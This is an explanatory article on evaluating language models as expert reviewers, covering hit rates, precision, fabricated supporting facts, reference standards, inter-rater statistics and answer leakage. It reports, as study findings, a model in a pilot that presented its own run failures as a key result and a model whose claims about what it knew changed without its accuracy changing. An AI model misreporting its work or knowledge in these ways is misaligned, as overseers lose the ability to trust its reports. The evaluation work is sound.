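# Testing a language model's expert judgements against human reviewers: hit rates, missed issues and fabricated claims

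## What a trial of a model's judgement measures

In a trial of a model's judgement, a large language model reviews cases, such as contracts, manuscripts, code changes or patient records, whose answers are already on record. The testers withhold those answers from the model and compare them with what it writes. An organisation considering giving a model some of its reviewing work can use such a trial to learn how often the model is right on the organisation's own cases and what kinds of mistake to expect.

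The arithmetic comes from medical testing, where researchers compare a new diagnostic test with a reference standard, the best available way to tell which patients have the disease. In a trial of a model's judgement, the reference standard is usually the decision of earlier human reviewers (who are sometimes wrong) or a later outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted.

### Why benchmark scores are not enough

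Buyers of models usually see benchmark scores first. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare many models. Whether the score bears on some other job depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the psychologists' term for how well a test measures what its users care about. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles presenting language-model benchmarks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 81% scored at least part of the answers by exact match, which works for multiple-choice answers but not for a page of comments on a contract.

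The result of a trial also depends on the items chosen. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would be a poor guide to its work with larger numbers. Similarly, a model's score on short textbook hazards could be a poor guide to its work on a firm's real risk assessments if those run to 80 pages of tables.

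An overall score also averages over domains. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Rankings can also differ within a single field. In *InclusionMed* (2026), an index built from five medical benchmarks, the model with the best overall score did not lead on reasoning, agency or tasks for healthcare professionals.

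Judging work may also be a different skill from doing it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. Random guessing would score 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the top models on general agentic benchmarks, which test multi-step work with tools. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking among models means little, but the gap between general benchmark results and performance on this task is harder to dismiss.

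An organisation deploys a model together with instructions, tools and software that feeds it documents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the ranking of such software can reverse from one model to the next, and advises organisations to test the exact combination they will use. It also recommends testing on internal tasks, because models may have seen public benchmark items in training. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports tests of 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. Given several tries, the models could solve nearly all of the tasks, but they were often inconsistent when a prompt was repeated or slightly reworded. This inconsistency matters when a model will review each contract only once.

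Benchmarks are still a decent way to draw up a shortlist, as a test at Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, suggests. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks from their ordinary work, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the output by the standard they apply to employees. The two best performers, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were both near the top of the index. But they met only 65% of the grading criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

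The details were more useful than the score because they revealed mistakes that an index can't show. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested a newer set of six models in November. None met the employee standard, including the two that by then topped the index.

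*Harder Than the Task* (2026) separates a task's technical difficulty from its organisational difficulty, meaning the coordination and governance around it, and argues that benchmarks leave the organisational part largely unmeasured. A trial on old cases also misses much of that part, but it uses the organisation's own documents, instructions and idea of a good review, so it gives error rates for that work rather than a place in a ranking.

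### Verdicts, findings and statements of fact

A trial can measure separate error rates for a review's verdict, its findings and the statements of fact behind them. The verdict is the overall decision on a case, such as pass or send back. It is wrong when the reviewer lets a faulty case through or stops a sound one. The findings are the separate points that the reviewer reports, and an issue is a real fault in the case. A known issue that the reviewer fails to report is a miss, and a finding that is not a real issue is a false alarm. Each finding rests on statements of fact. A statement is a fabrication if the case file or the cited source does not contain it or contradicts it.

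These errors can occur independently. Suppose a model reads a risk assessment for a pressure vessel and recommends sending it back because the relief valve is too small, citing a 2021 inspection report. If the valve is too small but the file contains no such report, the verdict and the finding are right but the supporting fact is fabricated. The report could also be real and the finding wrong, because a second valve protects the same vessel. The verdict could still be right by luck if the assessment should go back for a missing alarm test that the model didn't notice.

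Evaluations of AI peer reviewers have mostly compared verdicts. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, object that two reviews can reach the same verdict while naming entirely different problems. They split the human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 individual criticisms, which 45 scientists rated. For each criticism, a scientist first decided whether it was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they rated whether its evidence was sufficient.

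On the composite of all three ratings, a reviewer running on GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, 60.0% to 48.2%. But the AI reviewers raised more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human did. They made up for it because their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. An editor who saw only the composite, and not the separate ratings, would not have known to check for errors.

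### An invented trial with 25 cases

In an invented trial at an engineering firm, a model judges 25 risk assessments that human reviewers have already judged. The reviewers sent back 10 and passed 15. The model flags 8 of the 10 and 3 of the 15, so it agrees with the reviewers on 20 assessments. The reviewers also logged 60 issues, all of which the firm takes as real. The model reports 100 findings, of which 39 match a logged issue one to one. Adjudicators then check the other 61. These are qualified people who decide whether a finding is real, ideally without knowing its source. They find that 30 are real, 24 are mistaken and 7 are based on fabricated facts.

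The firm could report this trial under any of four headlines, all of them accurate.

| Headline | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 80% agreement | 20 of 25 cases | How often do the model and the people reach the same verdict? |
| 65% of logged issues found | 39 of 60 issues | How much of what the people caught does the model catch too? |
| 39% of findings matched | 39 of 100 findings | How much of the model's output repeats what the people had already written down? |
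| 69% of findings real | (39 + 30) of 100 findings | When an engineer opens one of the model's findings, how likely is it to be a real issue? |

Someone selling the model would probably quote the 80%, while a sceptic would quote the 39%. The 39% is easy to misread because 61 findings matched no logged issue, but only 31 of them were false alarms after adjudication. The 65% uses the same 39 matched findings as the 39%, but divides them by the 60 logged issues instead of the model's 100 findings.

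### Scoring the verdicts

Testers sort the verdicts into a two-by-two table, with the reference standard across the top and the model's decision down the side.

| | People sent back (faulty) | People passed (sound) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged | 8 true positives (TP) | 3 false positives (FP) | 11 |
| Model passed | 2 false negatives (FN) | 12 true negatives (TN) | 14 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 25 |

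The standard measures are all ratios of these cells.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (also recall or sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 8/10 = 80% |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 2/10 = 20% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 12/15 = 80% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 8/11 = 73% |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all cases | 10/25 = 40% |
| Agreement | (TP + TN) / all cases | 20/25 = 80% |

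Agreement, hit rate and specificity all come to 80% here by coincidence. A strict model that flagged all 10 faulty assessments and 5 sound ones would also agree with the people on 20 of 25. So would a lax model that flagged only 5 faulty assessments, but it would miss half of the faulty ones. A firm worried about accidents would want to know which model it was buying, and the agreement figure doesn't show this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, separates the calculations in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, with one appendix for sensitivity and specificity and another for agreement.

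The base rate, the share of cases that are truly faulty, connects the measures:

agreement = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × specificity

The formula shows why a useless reviewer can still have a high agreement rate. If one case in ten is faulty, a reviewer who passes every case agrees with the reference standard 90% of the time but has a hit rate of zero.

Precision shifts with the base rate as well. Suppose the firm moves the model from these 25 assessments to its everyday stream, where 10 in 100 are faulty, and the hit rate and specificity both stay at 80%. The model then flags 8 of the 10 faulty assessments and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Its precision is 8/26, or 31%, down from 73%, though the model itself has not changed at all. (With only 25 cases behind them, the 80% figures are themselves rough.)

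### Scoring the findings and their facts

The same formulas work for findings, except the one for specificity. The model found 39 of the 60 logged issues, a hit rate of 65%, and missed 21. Its precision is 69/100. Specificity can't be calculated because it requires a count of true negatives. Here those would be the faults that a risk assessment does not have and that the model rightly did not mention, which have no natural total. Testers can report false alarms per case instead. The example has 31 false alarms across 25 cases, so an engineer would have to read and reject about 1.2 per assessment.

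Hit rate and precision usually need separate evidence. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in AI research papers. To measure precision, they had people examine all 316 mistakes that the checker reported in 60 published papers. Of these, 263 (83.2%) were genuine. They could not calculate a hit rate from those papers because nobody had a full list of the mistakes in them, so they inserted 90 errors into copies of five other papers. The checker found 60.0% of the inserted errors. A reader who saw only the precision figure might overestimate how many mistakes the checker catches.

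Some researchers combine the two measures into F1, which is 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate). On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues derived from their ratings, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 41.4%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 48.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 50.5%. F1 makes models easy to rank, but it does not show whether a model misses too many real issues or reports too many false ones. It also depends on what counts as a real issue. The model in the invented trial has an F1 of 49% if only matched findings count towards precision and 67% if the adjudicated ones count too.

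The 31 false alarms include the 7 findings that rest on fabricated facts, but the firm has reason to count those 7 separately. An engineer can often dismiss other mistaken findings by thinking about the vessel. If a finding rests on a fabricated fact, she may look for an inspection report that does not exist, or she may believe the finding.

The fabrication rate also depends on whether statements or findings are counted. If each of the 100 findings rested on four statements of fact and each of the 7 contained one fabrication, fewer than 2% of the statements would be fabrications, but 7% of the findings would depend on one. Seven is a minimum because the adjudicators examined only the 61 unmatched findings, and a finding that matches a logged issue can still cite a page that is not in the file.

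## Deciding what counts as correct

The 80% hit rate in the invented trial assumes that the human reviewers were right about all 25 risk assessments. If an accident later showed that one of the three "sound" assessments the model flagged was faulty, the hit rate would rise from 8/10 to 9/11 and the specificity from 12/15 to 12/14, even though the model's output was the same. The firm could also have used a different reference standard, such as a panel of senior engineers, errors it had planted, or a record of what happened after the assessments.

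### The verdict on record

The recorded verdict is the easiest standard to obtain because the organisation already has it. A model's score against it shows how closely the model reproduces the organisation's existing practice. But that practice may be inconsistent, and an archive with only one verdict per case does not show how inconsistent it is.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, tested the consistency of its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021. Each time, the organisers picked about 10% of submissions at random and had two independent committees review each one. In 2021 the committees did not know about the experiment. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the 2014 results, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those from 2021.

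| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees split | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

The 23% figure slightly understates disagreement because it includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews, all counted as agreements. The committees disagreed on 27% of the 764 papers that both decided. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%.

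If a tester had scored one of the 2021 committees against the other as if it were a model, with rejection as the flag, the committee would have got 77% agreement, a hit rate of 85% and a specificity of 49%. A model with those scores would be doing as well as a full committee of experts, even though it would seem barely able to recognise a good paper. A model's agreement with past decisions therefore means little without knowing how well a second human review would agree with them. An organisation can find out by having other reviewers judge a sample of the old cases without seeing the first decisions.

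It also helps to know why reviewers disagree. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses they called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. A tester can check whether a model finds an incorrect proof, but a borderline paper may have no correct verdict at all. The 2021 organisers had asked committees to mark decisions that could go either way, and counting those cases as agreement reduced disagreement to 16%. An organisation could mark its own borderline cases before a trial and report them separately.

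Some of the disagreement between reviewers is probably permanent. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a statistical model to about 6,000 reviewer scores from 2014. After they removed each reviewer's general harshness or leniency, about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. They also warn against treating consistency as the goal, because two committees that accepted papers by the length of the reference list would agree perfectly and both be wrong.

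Recorded findings are less complete than recorded verdicts, because reviewers miss some issues and don't write down all the ones they notice. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, used human reviewers' comments on 350 code changes as the standard. Eight frontier models, tested by March 2026 and given only the changed lines, found between 15% and 31% of the issues that the reviewers had flagged. Kumar's conclusion that AI code review is still far below expert human performance may be right, but the percentages alone can't establish it, because a second human might also have missed most of the issues the first one raised. On the *Nature*-family papers that Kim and colleagues studied, a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the first one's points.

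### A panel of senior experts

If the record is too noisy, an organisation can ask its best people to judge the cases from scratch. Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) did this for contracts in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*. Their design is still a useful example, although the models are now several generations old and the researchers worked at Onit, which sells legal software.

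In one study, senior lawyers reviewed ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand, with the names changed. For each standard on the client's checklist, they decided whether the contract met it and marked the clause that settled the question. Their majority view became the reference standard for scoring junior lawyers, outsourced contract reviewers and six models. In deciding whether there was an issue, a version of GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.87, level with the outsourced reviewers and just ahead of the junior lawyers at 0.86.

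The senior lawyers, however, agreed with one another less than members of the other two groups did. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely several raters' answers move together, was 0.72, against 0.77 for the junior lawyers and a perfect 1.00 for the outsourced reviewers. Alpha tends to rise with the number of raters, so small differences between groups may mean nothing. Treating the seniors' majority vote as the correct answer hides their disagreement. Where they split, a model that gave the minority's answer lost as much credit as one that misread the contract.

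Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. The outsourced reviewers never disagreed among themselves, yet they missed 18% of the issues that most of the senior lawyers identified.

A panel can show whether a model's judgement resembles that of people the organisation trusts, on a question they all understood in the same way. It can't reveal a fault that the whole panel missed. The senior reviewers should work independently and without seeing the model's output, and the testers should keep the individual votes so that they can report the model's scores on unanimous and split items separately. A model that does badly only on split items is much less worrying than one that contradicts the whole panel.

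### Planted errors

Testers can avoid some disputes about what counts as correct by inserting faults themselves. They take a case that seems sound, change a number or delete a safeguard, and record what they did. They then know that the fault exists and where it is, so they can easily check whether the model or a human reviewer missed it.

The weakness of planted errors is that they may not resemble real ones. Qodo, which sells AI code review, built a benchmark by injecting 580 defects into 100 real code changes, and its own product beat seven rivals. In *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, DeepSource objects that a language model invented and inserted the bugs, and that there is no evidence that they resemble real defects in kind or subtlety. DeepSource has an interest in saying this because it competes with Qodo, but the objection is sound. A model may be good at finding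 the sort of error that a model would plant. People who plant errors have a similar problem, because they can only plant mistakes they can imagine.

The rest of the case may also contain real faults that the testers did not plant. If the model reports one, a scoring script will count it as a false alarm unless someone checks. Almost six issues per code change may be far more than reviewers usually face, so precision could be much lower in everyday use than on such a set, as it was when the invented firm's base rate dropped.

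### Later events

Later events sometimes show that a decision was wrong, such as when a programmer has to repair code that reviewers approved, a scientist withdraws a paper, or an appeal body overturns a refusal. These events can expose faults that every reviewer missed.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has an unusually good record of its bugs. Developers who fix a bug usually add a "Fixes:" line naming the earlier change that caused it. Testers can then give that earlier change to a model and see whether it finds the bug. The developers of Sashiko, an AI system that reviews kernel changes, ran this test on 1,000 recent issues. Gushchin (2026) reports in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, the project's March announcement, that Sashiko found 53% of the bugs using Gemini 3.1 Pro. He notes that human reviewers had missed all 1,000. Sashiko's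 documentation gives the figure as 53.6% and describes the system as "in some sense" already above the human level.

This comparison is unfair to the human reviewers because the test contains only bugs they missed, so their hit rate is necessarily zero. If Sashiko had been the only reviewer and the test had consisted of bugs it missed, Sashiko would have scored zero and people would probably have found some of them. The result is still good evidence for adding Sashiko to human review, because it found about half of these bugs, all of which human reviewers had let into the kernel. Its hit rate on findable bugs may be higher, since Gushchin notes that some of the 1,000, such as tricky build failures, are hard or impossible to spot by reading the code.

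The test also contains no code changes known to be sound, so it can't measure specificity. Gushchin calls false positives "much harder" to measure and asks for a vetted set of perfect changes. Based on limited manual checks, the documentation puts the false-positive rate "well within 20% range". A developer replying to the announcement thought the rate had to come down "a fair bit" before the memory-management part of the kernel adopted Sashiko's email reviews.

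Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used withdrawal comments to establish which errors a model should find. Researchers who post a paper on the arXiv preprint server can later withdraw it with a comment explaining why. Zhang and Abernethy started with 6,018 papers that a larger dataset listed as withdrawn for critical errors. Many comments mentioned only "some mistakes", so they used a model to pick out the 2,190 that seemed to specify the error. They then checked these by hand and kept 1,225. They removed several kinds of paper, including those with problems that nobody could have detected from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data.

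They tested five models, all available in May and June 2025, on 245 of the papers. Each model could list up to five critical problems per paper and scored a hit if one was the problem in the authors' comment. When the models received PDFs, OpenAI's o3 had a hit rate of 48.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11.0%. Claude's rate rose to 24.1% when it received LaTeX source wherever available, so part of its low score may have come from how it read the PDFs.

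The standard is also imperfect, because a comment such as "a crucial error in Lemma 2" doesn't identify the error, and authors may give an inaccurate reason for withdrawing. About four-fifths of the test papers were in mathematics or physics, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of research, such as clinical trials.

Later events reveal only some faults. A bug in a rarely used driver may go unnoticed for years, and most flawed papers are never withdrawn. A pressure vessel with an undersized relief valve can run without incident until it needs the valve. Testers should therefore treat a case without a later event as unknown. If they count it as sound and a model finds a hidden fault in it, they will wrongly record a false alarm. Recent cases are the least certain because their faults have had less time to appear.

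Decisions also affect which events can happen. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Decisions are overturned only when someone appeals, and the appeal body may have had evidence that was not in the original file. If so, the first reviewer (or the model) could have been right given the original file.

Even when an outcome is available for every case, it may not measure what the reviewers were judging. Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with citation counts seven years later. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers, but found one among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. The reviewers may still have judged the accepted papers correctly, because a correct and careful paper can attract few citations.

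### Writing the scoring rule

Whichever standard the testers choose, they should write the scoring rule before they see the model's output. Otherwise they will have to settle doubtful cases one by one, knowing which answer helps the model. These cases can change the hit rate substantially. Zhang and Abernethy used two judge models to decide whether a finding was "exactly the same problem" as the one in the authors' comment, and told them to answer "No" unless certain. On the same findings by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted hits on 80.4% of papers, while o3 counted hits on 50.2%. The published rate of 48.2% includes only hits for which both judges answered "Yes".

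A right verdict for a wrong reason should not count as a hit. In the pressure-vessel example, an engineer who checked only the relief valve would find nothing wrong and pass the assessment with the alarm test still missing. A verdict that is right by luck is also weak evidence of how the model will do on the next case. A model that flagged everything for random reasons would have a perfect hit rate on verdicts. If the model in the invented trial had no valid reason for two of its eight correct flags, its hit rate would fall from 80% to 60%.

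To apply this rule, testers need a reference standard that includes reasons as well as verdicts. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. When they asked for a revision, they recorded the main reason, which could be that the change didn't do its job, broke other code or contained poor-quality code. Martin and colleagues went further and scored the location of each issue. The GPT-4 version that scored 0.87 for deciding whether an issue existed scored only 0.69 for locating it.

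Some findings are partly right. A model might name the correct valve but misdescribe what is wrong with it. Sashiko's benchmark tool has a "Partially Detected" category for such cases, alongside "Detected" and "Missed". If each partial match earns half a point, a model with 30 full matches out of 60 issues gets the same score as one with 20 full and 20 partial matches, though users would care about the difference. It is better to report two hit rates, one with the partial matches and one without. The rule should also include an example or two of a partial match, since people will disagree about what counts as one.

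Evaluators also need to decide how to grade severity, because finding ten formatting errors does not make up for missing a disabled alarm. Kim and colleagues' raters sorted correct criticisms into those that would meaningfully improve the paper, marginal ones such as typos, and ones better left out. An engineering firm might instead grade each issue by the worst injury it could plausibly cause. People who have not seen the model's output should assign the grades, and the report should give a separate hit rate for the most serious grade. Weighted totals are less useful because the weights are usually arbitrary.

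Either the adjudicators or the model may answer "cannot tell". Adjudicators need this option when the file doesn't contain enough information to decide whether a finding is real. If 60 of 100 findings are real, 30 are not and 10 are undecidable, precision is between 60% and 70%, and the report should give that range. Dropping the undecidable findings would give 67% and make the result look more exact than it is. This matters for Sashiko because its documentation places most of the false positives in "a gray zone".

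"Cannot tell" may be the correct answer, for instance if the file lacks the drawing that would settle the question. Testers should decide in advance in which cases it is correct. They should also report how often the model gives this answer, because a model that gives it in all the hard cases can look very accurate.

The rule must also define what is in scope and what unit to count. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, classed about 9% of 466 findings as bugs that already existed in the surrounding code. Such a finding may be true and even valuable, but it is a burden for someone who only wanted to submit a small change. A separate "real but out of scope" category avoids counting it as a hit or a false alarm. The same analysis describes a dispute between two kernel maintainers over a hit rate of about 60%. Andrew Morton cited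 the rate in Sashiko's favour, and Lorenzo Stoakes replied that it was per review, not per comment. A review with one correct comment and four mistaken ones counts as a success when scored per review, even though only 20% of its comments are correct.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Even with a written rule, two experts will sometimes score the same finding differently. Testers can measure this by having both experts score a set of findings independently. The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of findings that both scored the same way.

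Percent agreement can be high by chance. If two raters each call 95% of findings real without reading them, they will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both try to correct for this with the same formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance agreement. In the next example, two raters gave these answers on 100 findings unrelated to those in the invented trial.

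| | Rater B: real | Rater B: not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: real | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Rater A: not real | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 90%. For kappa, chance agreement is the probability that both raters would say "real", plus the probability that both would say "not real", if each kept their own overall rate but answered independently:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

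kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

AC1 uses the average share of "real" answers, here 0.95, and estimates chance agreement as twice that share times its complement. The idea behind it is that raters guess only on the hard items, and that a very lopsided set probably contains few of those:

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.89

On the same data, kappa puts the raters' agreement slightly below chance and AC1 puts it close to perfect. Both calculations are correct. AC1 is high because the raters nearly always agree that a finding is real. Kappa is low because each rater called five findings "not real" and the other disagreed every time, so there is no evidence that they can agree on which findings are false alarms.

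Other patterns of answers help to show what each coefficient is sensitive to.

| Pattern | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "real" on 90, split 5 and 5 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Both say "real" on 45 and "not real" on 45, split 5 and 5 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A says "real" on 95, B says "real" on all 100 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 | 77% | 0.34 | 0.65 |

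In the third pattern, rater B could have approved every finding without reading it, and AC1 would still be 0.95. This is a good reason not to switch to AC1 just because kappa is low.

A published kappa is hard to interpret without the table of answers it was calculated from. Kumar, for example, reports a kappa of 0.75 in validating the judge model for SWE-PRBench. If both sides had used the two answers equally often, this would mean 87.5% agreement. If both had given one answer 90% of the time, it would mean 95.5%. A popular scale labels any kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", regardless of how lopsided the answers were. For the same reason, raters in a trial with a kappa of 0.7 weren't necessarily more careful than raters in a trial with a kappa of 0.4.

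Readers should look for the full two-by-two table, or at least the agreement on each answer separately. If false alarms are rare, testers can add more suspected ones to the set that both raters score, to better test whether the raters can recognise them. The resulting kappa applies to that enriched set and will usually be higher than the kappa on the ordinary mix of findings.

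## Setting up the trial so that the comparison is fair

A firm can have a sound reference standard and a written scoring rule and still get a misleading result. The cases may be unusual, the model may already know the answers, or the reviewers may have seen the model's output. Following these steps in order prevents most of the trouble:

1. State the decision that the trial will inform and the result that would settle it.
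2. Draw the cases.
3. Fix the scoring rule.
4. Freeze the model version, the prompt and the tools.
5. Run the model on every case, several times.
6. Score the output without knowing who or what produced it.
7. Report every case, including those where the run failed.

The first step is to specify the decision the trial will inform, because the other design choices depend on it. Suppose the engineering firm wants to know whether the model can replace the second of two human reviewers on pressure-vessel assessments. It then needs to test the model on assessments as they reach the second reviewer, and the hit rate on dangerous faults matters more than overall agreement. Before the trial, the firm should also write down the lowest hit rate and the most false alarms per assessment that it would accept. Otherwise someone can pick whichever of the four headlines suits them once the results are in.

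Freezing the set-up means recording more than the model's name. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, a review of such systems in medical laboratories, recommends that a laboratory consider retesting if it changes the model, prompts, task instructions, knowledge sources, interfaces or permissions. The firm should also buy access from an official source and record the exact version, because *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers of well-known models and found signs that some supplied a different model from the one they advertised. It should develop its prompt on separate practice cases, because tuning the prompt on the trial cases would make it look better than it is.

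### Drawing the cases

People asked for test cases tend to offer the ones they remember, such as a near-disaster or a fault that only one engineer spotted. A fairer method is to take every case between two dates, or a random sample from the full list, and to write down any exclusions beforehand.

Faulty cases may be rare. At the invented firm's everyday base rate of 10%, a random draw of 25 assessments would contain two or three faulty ones, too few to learn much about misses. The firm can deliberately include more, as it did in the trial, which had 10 faulty assessments. This is fair as long as the firm draws at random within the faulty and sound groups and does not present the precision or agreement measured on that mix as what its engineers will see in everyday use.

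A lung cancer study in Greater Manchester used two sets of cases to test image-analysis software, not a language model (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*). On X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed cancer, the software had a hit rate of 95.87%. It also flagged 21.64% of 13,802 consecutive X-rays requested by family doctors. Assuming that 1% of those patients had a detectable cancer, the study estimated a specificity of 79.11% and a precision of 4.43%. On a test set with equal numbers of cancers and non-cancers, the precision would have been about 82%.

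The cancer set included only X-rays on which the original human report had noted an abnormality that needed follow-up. That suits software meant to move urgent X-rays up the queue, but the 95.87% does not cover cancers that the human readers overlooked. Sashiko's test on Linux bugs, by contrast, included only bugs that people had missed.

Too many hard cases also distort the hit rate. If a model catches 90% of obvious faults and 50% of subtle ones, its hit rate is 82% in work where four in five faults are obvious, but 70% in a trial with equal numbers of each. Testers can correct for this only if they know how common each kind is in ordinary work. If they don't, they should report the two rates separately.

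### Keeping the answer from the model

Leakage occurs when information about the answer reaches the model by a route that will not exist in real use. The outcome may appear in the model's training data, in web search results or in the case file. Most measurements of leakage come from backtests of forecasts, in which testers ask a model to predict events that have already happened.

Even the choice of cases can reveal answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the testers could already grade it in 2025 can deduce that she did not, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. A trial consisting only of contracts that ended in court would give a similar hint.

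#### Training data

A model need not have memorised an answer for leakage to distort its score. Forecasting tests often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull on the forecast. If leaked information closes a share *w* of the gap between the honest forecast and the outcome, the remaining gap is (1 − *w*) times as large, so:

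share of the squared error removed = 1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose an honest forecast gives a 40% chance to an event that then happens, so its squared error is 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the largest possible reduction.

Zhang and Stadie also tested deliberate leaks. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, except that only one copy's news-style documents about forecasting questions stated the outcomes. That copy's advantage grew with the number of documents per question and was largest on the hardest questions, but the formula overestimated the advantage on those questions.

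The obvious safeguards against a model already knowing the outcome, such as telling it to answer as if it were an earlier date, don't work well. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction with multiple-choice questions about past American economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 correctly answered 76% of the questions that simple guessing rules could not solve, where chance was about 27%. When asked to recall the values, it claimed to know only 38% of them. With the instruction to answer as of a past date, its claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1% but its accuracy barely changed, so the instruction had mostly changed what the model reported knowing.

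Another common check compares scores on cases from before and after the training cut-off, the date when the model's training data is supposed to end. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions settled after each model's documented cut-off. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, so they would have failed the check even though they could not have memorised the answers. Models legitimately know more about the period just before their cut-off, so their forecasts get worse as events move further past it.

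The better remedy is to use cases decided after the cut-off, with some margin. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cut-off dates to inform users, not to guarantee that no later information got in. They suggest adding a buffer of a few months or using the model's release date as the limit. Developers are also trying to reduce this leakage through training. *TEMPO* (2026) reduced leakage on legal outcomes, salaries and share rankings from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%, but some remains, so the test is still not clean.

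The model is more likely to have seen the test cases in training if they are public. Linux bug fixes are on the open web, whereas a firm's unpublished risk assessments are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. Using cases more recent than the training data avoids this problem, but if the reference standard is a later event, these cases are also the least certain because the event has had less time to occur.

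#### Web search

A model with web access can look up the answer, and a date filter is weak protection. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested searches on about 390 settled forecasting questions, asking Google and DuckDuckGo only for pages from before each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. In one case, a list of related stories beside a 2016 article mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which settled the question.

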